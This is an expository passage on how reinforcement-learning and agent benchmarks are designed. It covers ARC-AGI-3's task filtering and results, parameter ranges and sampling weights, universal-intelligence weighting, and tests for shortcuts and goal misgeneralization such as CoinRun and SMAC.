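ARC-AGI-3 is a recent set of hand-built interactive games whose designers have published their selection rules in unusual detail. Many entrants are language models, unlike in most RL benchmarks, but the interaction is the same. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, takes an action, and sees the result. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes every environment as the work of human game designers.

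The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the benchmark's games were filtered. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Random play of up to a million steps must not beat any level after the introductory one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them had to complete every level without having seen the game before. Games that failed went back to their developers.

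Humans can solve 100% of the environments because the last filter kept only those that people had solved. A game could pass even if eight of its ten testers failed, so 100% is not the success rate of a typical person. The filter does ensure that every game can be solved, a guarantee that many generated benchmarks lack.

The designers also chose how the 25 public games would differ from the 110 private ones that count towards the score. The private games are harder and mostly use other mechanics. Experience with earlier versions had made the foundation wary of leaks. In a test on one of those versions, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. Memory alone can be enough to score well on public games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

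The choice of games can also determine whether a harness, the software around a model, appears very effective or useless. The model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on a few public games. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without that harness.

In March 2026, the best model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard was Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. Scores have since risen, partly because the test setup changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 scored higher when it kept its earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model under two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the other,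 a "provider adapter", also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. At "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. It needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware, with a score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another offline entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model that writes down the rules it has confirmed. The competition scores aren't directly comparable with the adapter results because the hardware, the harness and the set of games differ.

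The leaderboard results show how quickly tasks chosen for their difficulty can become easy for models. The designers chose games that people could solve but frontier models could not at the time of release. Six months later, a leading model solved nearly all of them under one setup. Its score of 99.9% left almost no room to distinguish a better agent from a good one, though scores under the standard harness still left plenty.

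### Drawing tasks from the world

Designers can instead use surveys or records to choose tasks. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected about 2,000 everyday activities from sources such as time-use surveys and how-to articles. They asked members of the public to rate how much they would want a robot to do each one, and used the ratings to build a benchmark of 1,000 household activities. People wanted help with tedious work such as cleaning far more than with leisure.

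The survey replaces the designers' guess about what matters with evidence, but several choices remain. People could rate only the activities on the list, and their ratings measure how much they would like help with an activity, which is weak evidence of how often it comes up. Someone then has to define when a room counts as clean, and the simulator has to be able to represent dirt. Limited resources narrow the selection further, and the paper's own experiments with learned policies covered three of the 1,000 activities.

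*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from a domain with better statistics. The agent controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a simulated building. Taboga and colleagues argue that tasks in robotics benchmarks such as Meta-World+ vary too little, often differing only in a friction value or a target position. Their benchmark has 6,000 buildings of six types, and the number of controls ranges from two in a house to 36 in a medium-sized office. The houses come from a generator that reproduces the statistics of Québec's housing stock. The other five types come from reference designs in a North American engineering standard, with sizes, windows and insulation sampled within limits that suit the local climate.

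Only the houses follow a measured population. The commercial buildings are plausible under the standard, but nobody has weighted them by how many such buildings exist. Each type contributes 1,000 buildings, so houses make up a sixth of a plain average over the dataset. That share suits a study of transfer between building types but would be much too low for a company that mostly serves homes.

The choice of building type has a large effect on results. Taboga and colleagues trained PPO on individual test buildings and compared it with a conventional controller. With a constant target of 21°C and no charge for energy, PPO beat the controller in all eight houses in one season and in none in the other. It lost in all eight retail stores in both seasons. A designer could report that RL clearly beats conventional control or that it never does, depending on the building and the time of year. The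 conventional controller also had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its settings on the test buildings.

The goals in this benchmark are also human choices. Some tasks use random target temperatures, which Taboga and colleagues included to make the problem harder, though they admit that real occupants don't behave this way. They also tried several penalties for energy use. Under a high penalty, the policy for a small office learned to switch the whole system off. They settled on a moderate penalty, 0.5, because it produced no such degenerate policy on any building in a small test set. That is a reasonable way to get a usable benchmark, but it means the behaviour of current agents has influenced a task that was supposed to come from the real world.

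Simulation speed may also affect which tasks are chosen. Simulating a step takes 0.021 milliseconds for a house and 0.410 for a medium-sized office, about twenty times as long. The paper's main experiment on adapting to unfamiliar buildings uses houses, which are the fastest type to simulate and also the simplest, with one temperature zone each. An office has many zones that affect one another, so the result may not carry over to offices.

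Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried an easier approach, keeping the task artificial and taking only the images from the real world. They replaced the black background of Atari games with videos of driving. In the game Amidar, two of the algorithms, PPO and ACKTR, did almost as well as usual when the background was random noise, but their scores collapsed when it was real video. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have greatly overstated how well these two algorithms cope with distracting images.

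Zhang and colleagues picked 16 games, mainly ones with black backgrounds because those backgrounds were easy to replace. They used only driving videos and drew on the same pool of 840 for both training and testing, so the test doesn't measure how a policy handles footage it has never seen.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the videos on four simulated robots, and scores hardly fell. To find out why, they replaced the camera image with pure noise, and PPO and A2C still learned equally good policies. The policies were evidently producing a fixed pattern of movement without using the image. They left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark. This was another choice about which tasks to include, and a well-founded one, because a policy that ignores the image can't be used to measure robustness to changes in it.

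### Why designers still pick tasks by hand

Every way of choosing tasks involves some selection, so hand-picked tasks don't have to be judged against a perfectly neutral alternative. They also make failures easier to diagnose. When an agent fails in a maze of connected rooms, a researcher can watch it and see whether it misses doors or revisits the same room. A low average over ten thousand random mazes doesn't show what went wrong. People can also choose tasks for their consequences. A hospital that wants a delivery robot cares about a blocked emergency exit, even if one rarely appears in its records.

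Small task sets are also easier to check carefully. The ARC Prize Foundation could have ten people try every game because there were few enough games to try. But each task in a small set has a large effect on the overall score, and developers soon memorize a public set. Keeping test tasks private helps with memorization, but each task still has a large effect on the score.

The strongest argument concerns structures that random sampling almost never produces. Suppose a program places 50 wall blocks at random on a 13-by-13 grid. The probability that a given row becomes a wall with exactly one gap is

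$$13\cdot\frac{\binom{156}{38}}{\binom{169}{50}}\approx 1.6\times10^{-6}$$

The 13 counts the possible positions of the gap, and the fraction is the share of all layouts that contain one such wall. This wall would divide the maze in any of the 22 rows and columns that are not edges, so about one random maze in 29,000 has one. A maze of sixteen rooms needs several long walls at once, and no random sample of practical size will contain such a maze. But a robot in an office building meets walls with a single door on every floor. The random generator gives almost no weight to one of the most common obstacles that robot faces, so drawing the rooms by hand brings the test closer to its target.

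## Setting parameter ranges and sampling weights

After choosing a task, the designer decides how far each parameter can vary and how often to sample each value. For a walking robot, floor friction might range from 0.1 to 1.0, with every value equally likely. Papers often list these choices in an appendix table with little explanation, but the choices determine both the levels in $\Theta$ and the weights $w(\theta)$.

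### Where the numbers come from

Some ranges describe the physical world. The robot in *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) trains with objects that weigh between 0.4 and 1.2 kilograms, and a user can check that range by weighing the objects the robot will handle. Other ranges are round margins around a default. The same paper multiplies the robot's friction by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. A 25% margin is easy to report and copy, but it has no basis in the physics of surfaces.

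Designers also inherit ranges. Zouitine and colleagues based those in their Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite on earlier papers about robust training methods. This makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but it also carries over the earlier papers' choices. Four of the suite's ranges show how uneven these can be:

| Parameter | Normal value | Range | Relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
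| HalfCheetah, floor friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.25 to 10 times |
| HalfCheetah, torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 | 0.02 to 1.1 times |
| Ant, torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 9 times |
| Ant, mass of front left leg | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.25 to 75 times |

The suite tests policies on an evenly spaced grid over these ranges. On HalfCheetah, about 92% of the friction range lies above the normal value, and about 91% of the torso-mass range lies below its normal value, so the average score mostly reflects performance with a light torso and extra grip. At the top of the last range, one of Ant's legs weighs nine times as much as its torso normally does. Such a setting can be a useful stress test, but it provides weak evidence about any robot somebody might build.

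The suite also includes tests that push the robots with outside forces, which range from −3 to 3 for every robot. HumanoidStandup's torso is 25 times as heavy as Ant's, so the same push disturbs Ant far more.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varies HalfCheetah's friction between 0.25 and 1.75 times its default, while Zouitine and colleagues go up to 10 times. A claim of "robustness to friction on HalfCheetah" could refer to either benchmark, even though the two apply friction to different parts of the simulation. There is no settled convention for these choices. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both Zouitine and colleagues' suite and Robust Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

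Making every range very wide doesn't solve the problem, because the average test score then includes many conditions that nobody will meet. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in training, where a wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator but makes learning harder and may make the policy more cautious.

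*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how the choice of parameter ranges affected a walking robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on narrow ranges, 0.27 on wide ranges and 0.20 on ranges in between. The lowest error was expected, because the researchers had tuned the in-between ranges for this robot. The choice of ranges made little difference to sideways speed or turning.

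In a broader comparison, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained several algorithms on ranges from narrow to very wide and tested them under shifted conditions. The wide ranges did not consistently beat narrower ones, even though they overlapped with the test conditions. On the finger-spin task, narrow training did well although every test condition lay outside the training range. The best width depended on the task and the algorithm, so a benchmark that prescribes one training range for all algorithms will favour those that suit it.

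### Testing inside and outside the training range

Packer and colleagues made the relation between training and test ranges explicit. They built three versions of each of six simulated tasks. The default version uses standard parameter values. The random version draws each parameter from an interval around the default, and the extreme version draws it from two intervals further out. HalfCheetah's ranges are typical:

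| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The *interpolation* score is the success rate of a policy trained and tested on the random version. The *extrapolation* score is the geometric mean of the success rates in three harder cases: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. Because this mean is the cube root of the three rates' product, one complete failure brings the score to zero.

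A different method leads on each of the two scores. EPOpt-PPO, which concentrates its training on the worst tenth of episodes, leads on interpolation with 85%, against 77% for the standard algorithm A2C. On extrapolation, A2C leads 64% to 59%, though that gap is smaller than the variation between EPOpt-PPO's training runs.

Extrapolation is also harder in some tasks than in others. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, A2C scores 100% on interpolation and 94% on extrapolation. On Hopper, PPO succeeds in 86% of episodes under default conditions, but scores 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues attribute such differences to their choice of environments and ranges. Averaging extrapolation scores over tasks therefore mixes mild tests with severe ones.

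The design leaves out a large region that readers might assume it covers. In the extreme version, every parameter is outside its random interval at the same time, so a HalfCheetah with normal power and density but very low joint friction appears in neither version. For each of the three parameters, the random and extreme intervals have the same total width, so each version fills $(1/2)^3=1/8$ of the full space, and the remaining three quarters have zero weight in both. Zhao and colleagues summarize the extreme test as a single wider interval around the default, which would include the missing region.

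### Ranges tuned to an agent

Packer and colleagues chose their ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. This tuning serves the same purpose as picking tasks that current agents can partly solve, but it makes the ranges depend on the designer's reference agent.

Suppose a walking policy, C, fails whenever friction is below 0.3 but can carry any load up to 10 kilograms. A second policy, D, fails whenever the load is above 5 kilograms but can walk on any floor with friction of at least 0.1. Both always succeed on a test with friction between 0.5 and 1.0 and loads up to 4 kilograms, so the test is too easy.

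A designer who uses C as the reference and aims for 50% success has to make the floor more slippery. With friction between 0.1 and 0.5, C scores 50% and D scores 100%. A designer who uses D as the reference has to add weight instead. With loads between 0 and 10 kilograms, D scores 50% and C scores 100%. Both designers followed the same procedure with the same target, but their benchmarks rank the policies in opposite order.

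In this example, tuning puts the reference agent at a disadvantage because the designers look for conditions in which it fails. Selecting Atari games that existing agents could partly solve instead favours the reference agents.

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tuned the strength of a disturbance to one of the two groups they compared. The study tested three *offline* methods, which learn only from recorded data, against three *online* methods, which learn by interacting with the environment. To simulate motor faults, it changed each motor command $a_i$ to

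$$a_i'=(1+\delta_i)\,a_i,\qquad -\epsilon\le\delta_i\le\epsilon$$

Each $\delta_i$ stays fixed for an episode. With $\epsilon=0.3$, each motor can be up to 30% too strong or too weak. The faults were either random or adversarial. For the adversarial faults, an algorithm searched for the combination that most reduced a policy's return.

Ayabe and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by testing the offline methods at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. They used 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the damage levelled off, and 0.5 for Ant, where the offline methods' returns fell below zero. They then compared both groups of methods at those strengths. The table gives the average return of the three methods in each group.

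| Robot | $\epsilon$ | Offline, no fault | Online, no fault | Offline, adversarial | Online, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.3 | 2533 | 3039 | 376 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 10814 | 7187 | 595 | 4180 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 4467 | 5641 | −1280 | 1427 |

The paper concludes that offline methods are more vulnerable than online ones. The difference on HalfCheetah is large, and the offline methods probably do fail at weaker faults there. But the gap was measured at a fault strength where the offline methods had already failed. It might have been smaller if the fault had been weak enough for both groups to withstand or strong enough to make both fail. In another of the paper's experiments, on Ant with $\epsilon=0.3$, the same offline methods averaged 1689 instead of −1280. That experiment left out the online methods, so it can't show how the gap would have changed.

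The type of fault also matters. Under random faults on HalfCheetah, the offline methods kept their lead, scoring 7756 against 5997. Plotting both groups over the whole range of fault strengths would have been more informative than comparing them at one strength.

Designers can also automate the tuning. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma et al., 2025) uses language models to set the parameters of tests for other language models. A person describes the test and lists its parameters, which for a simulated airline help desk include the number of passengers (one to three) and the number of actions a request requires (one to six). A designer model proposes values, a program uses them to generate problems, and a target model tries to solve the problems. The designer model receives the target model's score and proposes new values. After ten rounds, the procedure keeps the values that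 brought the score closest to a chosen success rate, such as 25% or 75%.

With GPT-5 as the designer model, the success rate of the target model, o4-mini, differed from the chosen rate in the final tests by an average of 9 points on arithmetic puzzles, 5 on spatial reasoning and 13 on the airline task. With random search that kept a memory of good settings, the differences were 13, 8 and 21 points. These averages are uncertain because each rests on three repetitions. The differences were also smaller during the search than in the final tests, rising from 0.4 to 5.3 points on spatial reasoning, for example. This is expected because the best result from ten small trials is partly due to luck.

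The automation reduces the designer's work, but the test still depends on a reference agent. Dsouza and colleagues note that a test that is hard for the target model may be moderately hard for a stronger one. A designer could retune the test for each new model, but if every version aims for a score of 50%, every model will score about 50% and the scores won't show progress. Comparing models requires using the same version for all of them.

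People still chose the parameters and their limits. When Dsouza and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 propose parameters for the airline task, the procedure came within 1 or 2 points of some medium and hard targets. It missed the easier targets by up to 24 points, compared with up to 16 for the parameters people chose.

A designer can reduce the dependence by tuning on several agents that are not part of the comparison. Tuning on several robot bodies also helps, since a range that is moderate for one robot may be severe for another. One benchmark includes five four-legged robots, but its ranges were tuned on only one.

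### "Uniform" depends on the scale

After setting the limits, many designers make all values equally likely. This still involves a choice of scale, even if it seems neutral, because a distribution can be uniform on one scale and far from uniform on another.

Suppose a walking policy fails whenever friction is below 0.2 and succeeds otherwise, and that the range is 0.1 to 1.0. If every friction value is equally likely, the policy succeeds on

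$$\frac{1.0-0.2}{1.0-0.1}\approx 89\%$$

of levels. A designer might instead use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. Friction between 0.1 and 0.2 is then as likely as friction between 0.2 and 0.4. The success rate becomes

$$\frac{\ln(1.0/0.2)}{\ln(1.0/0.1)}\approx 70\%$$

A third designer might think in terms of stopping distance, which is proportional to one divided by friction. If every stopping distance is equally likely, the policy succeeds on only 44% of levels. Moving the lower limit from 0.1 to 0.05 changes all three figures, though the policy is the same:

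| Equally likely values of | Range 0.1 to 1.0 | Range 0.05 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 89% | 84% |
| Logarithm of friction | 70% | 54% |
| Stopping distance | 44% | 21% |

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason can't settle the choice, because it doesn't specify which quantity should have the equal weights.

In Packer and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, the strength of the car's push is sampled uniformly from 0.0005 to 0.005, with a default of 0.001. The push is therefore stronger than the default in 89% of levels, which makes the hill easier to climb if the car's mass stays the same. Log-uniform sampling would reduce that share to 70%.

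*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) samples joint stiffness uniformly when training its humanoid and log-uniformly when training its wheeled robot. The wheeled robot's stiffness ranges from 0.3 to 3 times normal, so about 52% of draws make its joints softer than normal, compared with about 26% if the same range were sampled uniformly.

Log-uniform sampling suits quantities that vary by large factors, but it gives more weight to small values than uniform sampling does, and a designer needs a reason to think those values matter. Measurements of real floors would be better than either rule. Without them, a designer can plot success against friction, which shows the drop in success at a friction of 0.2 whatever the weights are.

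### Many parameters at once

Most benchmarks vary several parameters together and draw each one independently. With eight parameters, the chance that at least one falls in the top tenth of its range is

$$1-0.9^8\approx 57\%$$

When eight parameters are sampled independently and each has a 10% chance of being very high, more than half of the levels have at least one very high value. The chance that all eight are very high is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million, so a test of a million random levels would have only about a 1% chance of including such a level. An evenly spaced grid with ten values per parameter would include one, but it would need 100 million levels.

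The effect of sampling parameters independently depends on how they vary together in the world. On a very cold day, a delivery robot may have a weak battery and stiff joints and be travelling on icy pavement. If a benchmark includes each condition independently in a tenth of levels, all three occur together in one level in a thousand. If cold weather brings all three together on 5% of days, the benchmark gives the combination a fiftieth of the weight it should have. A policy that handles each condition alone but fails when all three coincide would lose only 0.1 percentage points on the benchmark, but 5 in use.

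Independent draws also produce levels that are physically impossible or very unlikely. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum upwards. Packer and colleagues draw the length, mass and moment of inertia (how hard it is to make a body rotate) of its links independently, each from 0.75 to 1.25 times the default. For links of the same shape, moment of inertia is proportional to mass times length squared, so a link that is 25% longer and 25% heavier should have $1.25^3\approx1.95$ times the default moment of inertia, but the benchmark draws at most 1.25 times.

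*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* has a similar problem if its draws are independent. For the humanoid, static friction, which resists the start of sliding, ranges from 0.3 to 1.6. Dynamic friction, which resists sliding once it has started, ranges from 0.3 to 1.2. Dynamic friction is normally lower than static friction, but independent uniform draws would make it higher in about 35% of levels.

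Unrealistic combinations can affect training as well as testing. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy can learn the wrong regularities from them, and recommends plausible ranges with dependencies between parameters. *Whole-Body Dexterity*, for example, scales its objects' inertia with their mass. A designer could also draw static friction first, then draw dynamic friction as a fraction of it. For the delivery robot, the designer could draw the temperature and derive the battery, joint and pavement conditions from it. Each dependency adds an assumption, but treating quantities with a common cause as independent is usually a worse assumption.

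### Correcting the weights for a known use

A user who knows how often each condition will occur can correct a benchmark's weights afterwards. If $q(\theta)$ is the probability of a level in use, the expected success rate there is

$$Q(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}q(\theta)\,p_\pi(\theta)=\sum_{\theta}w(\theta)\,\frac{q(\theta)}{w(\theta)}\,p_\pi(\theta)$$

In practice, the user multiplies the result of each test episode by $q(\theta)/w(\theta)$ and takes the average.

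Suppose a benchmark has 80% dry levels and 20% wet ones, and a policy succeeds on 95% of the dry levels and 55% of the wet ones. Its score is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.55=0.87$. A user who expects equal shares of dry and wet ground gives each dry episode a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each wet episode a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$, which lowers the score to 0.75.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of the new score rests on a fifth of the episodes. A standard approximation for the effective number of episodes is

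$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the weight of episode $i$. Here, 1,000 episodes carry about as much information as 640 episodes drawn at the right proportions. The approximation assumes that results vary equally in both conditions. In this example they vary more on wet ground, where the policy succeeds about half the time. If the user averages the dry and wet results separately and then combines them, the estimate is about as precise as one from 455 episodes split evenly.

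If a benchmark samples uniformly from ranges wider than deployment requires, the share of relevant levels shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. For example, if deployment conditions fill only the lower half of each of eight ranges, $1/2^8$ of the levels are relevant, or about four in 1,000 test episodes.

Reweighting also can't supply results for levels outside the benchmark's support. If 10% of the ground in deployment is icy and the benchmark has no ice, $w(\theta)$ is zero for those levels and the ratio is undefined. The user can then only bound the true success rate. With 45% dry, 45% wet and 10% icy ground, the dry and wet parts contribute 0.675, so the rate is between 0.675 and 0.775.

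The method also assumes that wet levels in the benchmark resemble the wet ground where the policy will be used, and that the user knows $q$. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is generally impossible to accurately predict and model the conditions an agent will meet in the real world. But a rough estimate of $q$ can still be useful if the benchmark publishes results for each condition, because the user can then check whether the ranking of policies changes across plausible values of $q$.

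### Weighting environments by simplicity

When no particular use is in view, there is no $q$ to estimate. A general rule for the weights might then seem to remove the designer altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a rule in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and include every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity instead:

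$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They want agents that follow this principle to do well on average. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a complex environment and so has a small weight.

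No program can calculate $K$ exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The weighting also favors very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex, so an agent's ability to handle complicated conditions would hardly count.

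A more basic difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language, which is formalised here as a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. The choice of machine can greatly affect the weights, although Legg and Hutter argue that it hardly matters. Their argument is that any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to $K$. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translation program can reduce that weight by a factor of about a million.

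*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that changing the weights on environments can take an agent from the highest possible score to almost zero. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score for a given reference machine. The argument constructs an environment that gives no reward after the first action AIXI would choose and full reward forever after any other first action. On a suitable second machine, this environment has such a short program that it receives 99% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

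They also proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Hutter co-authored both the proposal and this result. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already observed that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its result in any single environment.

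Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but excluding them requires a definition of "natural". One proposal is to allow only machines that need short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. Another would derive the weights from how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution it needs doesn't exist. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the machine with the fewest internal states. That would give a definite answer, but there are several other ways to measure a machine's simplicity, and the designer still has to choose among them.

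## Testing for features the designer never varied

Ranges and weights apply only to the parameters that a designer chose to vary. Other features of the environment stay fixed or always appear together with the goal. In a set of simulated offices, for example, every exit might have a lamp above it. An agent can then find every exit by learning to head for lamps. The lamp is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts success in the training tasks without being part of the intended skill.

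### Why ordinary test levels miss a shortcut

Compare a policy that heads for exits with one that heads for lamps. As long as every exit has a lamp and there are no other lamps, the two succeed equally often on every level, so their scores are equal:

$$S(\pi_{\text{exit}})-S(\pi_{\text{lamp}})=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}w(\theta)\left[p_{\text{exit}}(\theta)-p_{\text{lamp}}(\theta)\right]=0$$

Changing the weights doesn't separate the policies. Testing on more levels doesn't either, because the generator places the lamp the same way in held-out levels. If the lamp hangs somewhere else in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of levels, the policies' scores can differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

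*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in new settings but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper gives two requirements for this failure. First, the training levels must be varied enough to teach general skills, because otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions. Second, another goal must coincide with the intended one in training but not in the test. The agent may still learn the intended goal, but Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the other one more readily when that goal is simpler to recognise or gives more frequent feedback.

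### The coin at the end of the level

Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game that is part of Procgen. A character starts at the far left, runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for touching a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The level generator varies the obstacles but always puts the coin at the end.

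Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still ran competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin often lies in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would pass through the coin's position if the coin were invisible. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why this baseline matters. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. If $p$ is the agent's rate and $b$ the baseline's, the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved is

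$$\frac{p-b}{1-b}=\frac{0.5913-0.5550}{1-0.5550}\approx 8\%$$

The replication suggests that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so even that 8% may have nothing to do with the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

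Varying a feature in 2% of levels is useful in training but far too little for a test. Suppose an agent always runs right and touches a randomly placed coin in 55% of levels. If 2% of the test levels have such a coin, its score falls by only $0.02\times0.45$, or 0.9 percentage points. Most evaluators would attribute a loss that small to chance. Detecting a shortcut requires a separate set of levels in which the feature always varies.

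There was also a wall behind the coin, so an agent could have learned to run to the wall instead of to the right. Langosco and colleagues separated these explanations by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. PPO also trains a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The two networks had learned different shortcuts, even though they had trained together on the same levels.

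The amount of variation needed differs between games. In a maze where the agent looks for cheese, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and agents went to that corner in the test wherever the cheese was. Letting the cheese appear in a region around the corner during training stopped this only when the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was offered a red line and a yellow gem in the test, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training levels had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

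### StarCraft policies that see almost nothing

A designer can also look for shortcuts without changing any levels by training a policy that lacks the information the task supposedly requires. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit on a team that fights the game's built-in AI. Each battle starts with the same units in the same positions every time.

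*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained policies that received only the unit's identity and the number of steps since the battle began. These blind policies couldn't see enemies or allies and could only learn what each unit should do at each step. On four battles, the blind version of the MAPPO algorithm won as often as the version with normal observations. On several others it won less often but still had a high win rate. Blind policies failed to learn a good strategy on only four of the 14 battles.

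This result concerns the benchmark and doesn't prove that ordinary policies ignore their observations. Ellis and colleagues therefore also examined policies trained normally with another algorithm, QMIX. They hid all the observations and tried to predict these policies' estimates of future reward from the step number alone. The error was below 12% of the average estimate on all but one of the battles they examined, so the step number contained most of the information needed to predict the estimates.

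SMACv2, the new version of SMAC, draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle. A blind policy learned no good strategy on any of the new battles, including those that normal policies often won. Some regularities remain. In one of the two types of starting position, the enemies begin at the mirror image of the team's own positions, so an agent could infer where they are without seeing them. A designer who randomises one feature should check whether the new distribution makes it predictable from another.

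### Making Atari games easier

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, each player moves a paddle up and down. The computer opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the ball and that paddle are usually at nearly the same height. Earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. Researchers couldn't see this from maps of which parts of the image affected an agent's decisions, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

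Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested for this shortcut by changing the opponent so that, after it returns the ball, its paddle stays still until the agent has hit the ball back. The change is part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the variations overwrite values in the console's memory during play.

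Most of the variations are meant to make the games easier. If an agent does worse on a harder game, it may have relied on a shortcut, or the game may demand more skill. Making the game easier should rule out the second explanation. Blüml and colleagues also tested people to check that the games were easier.

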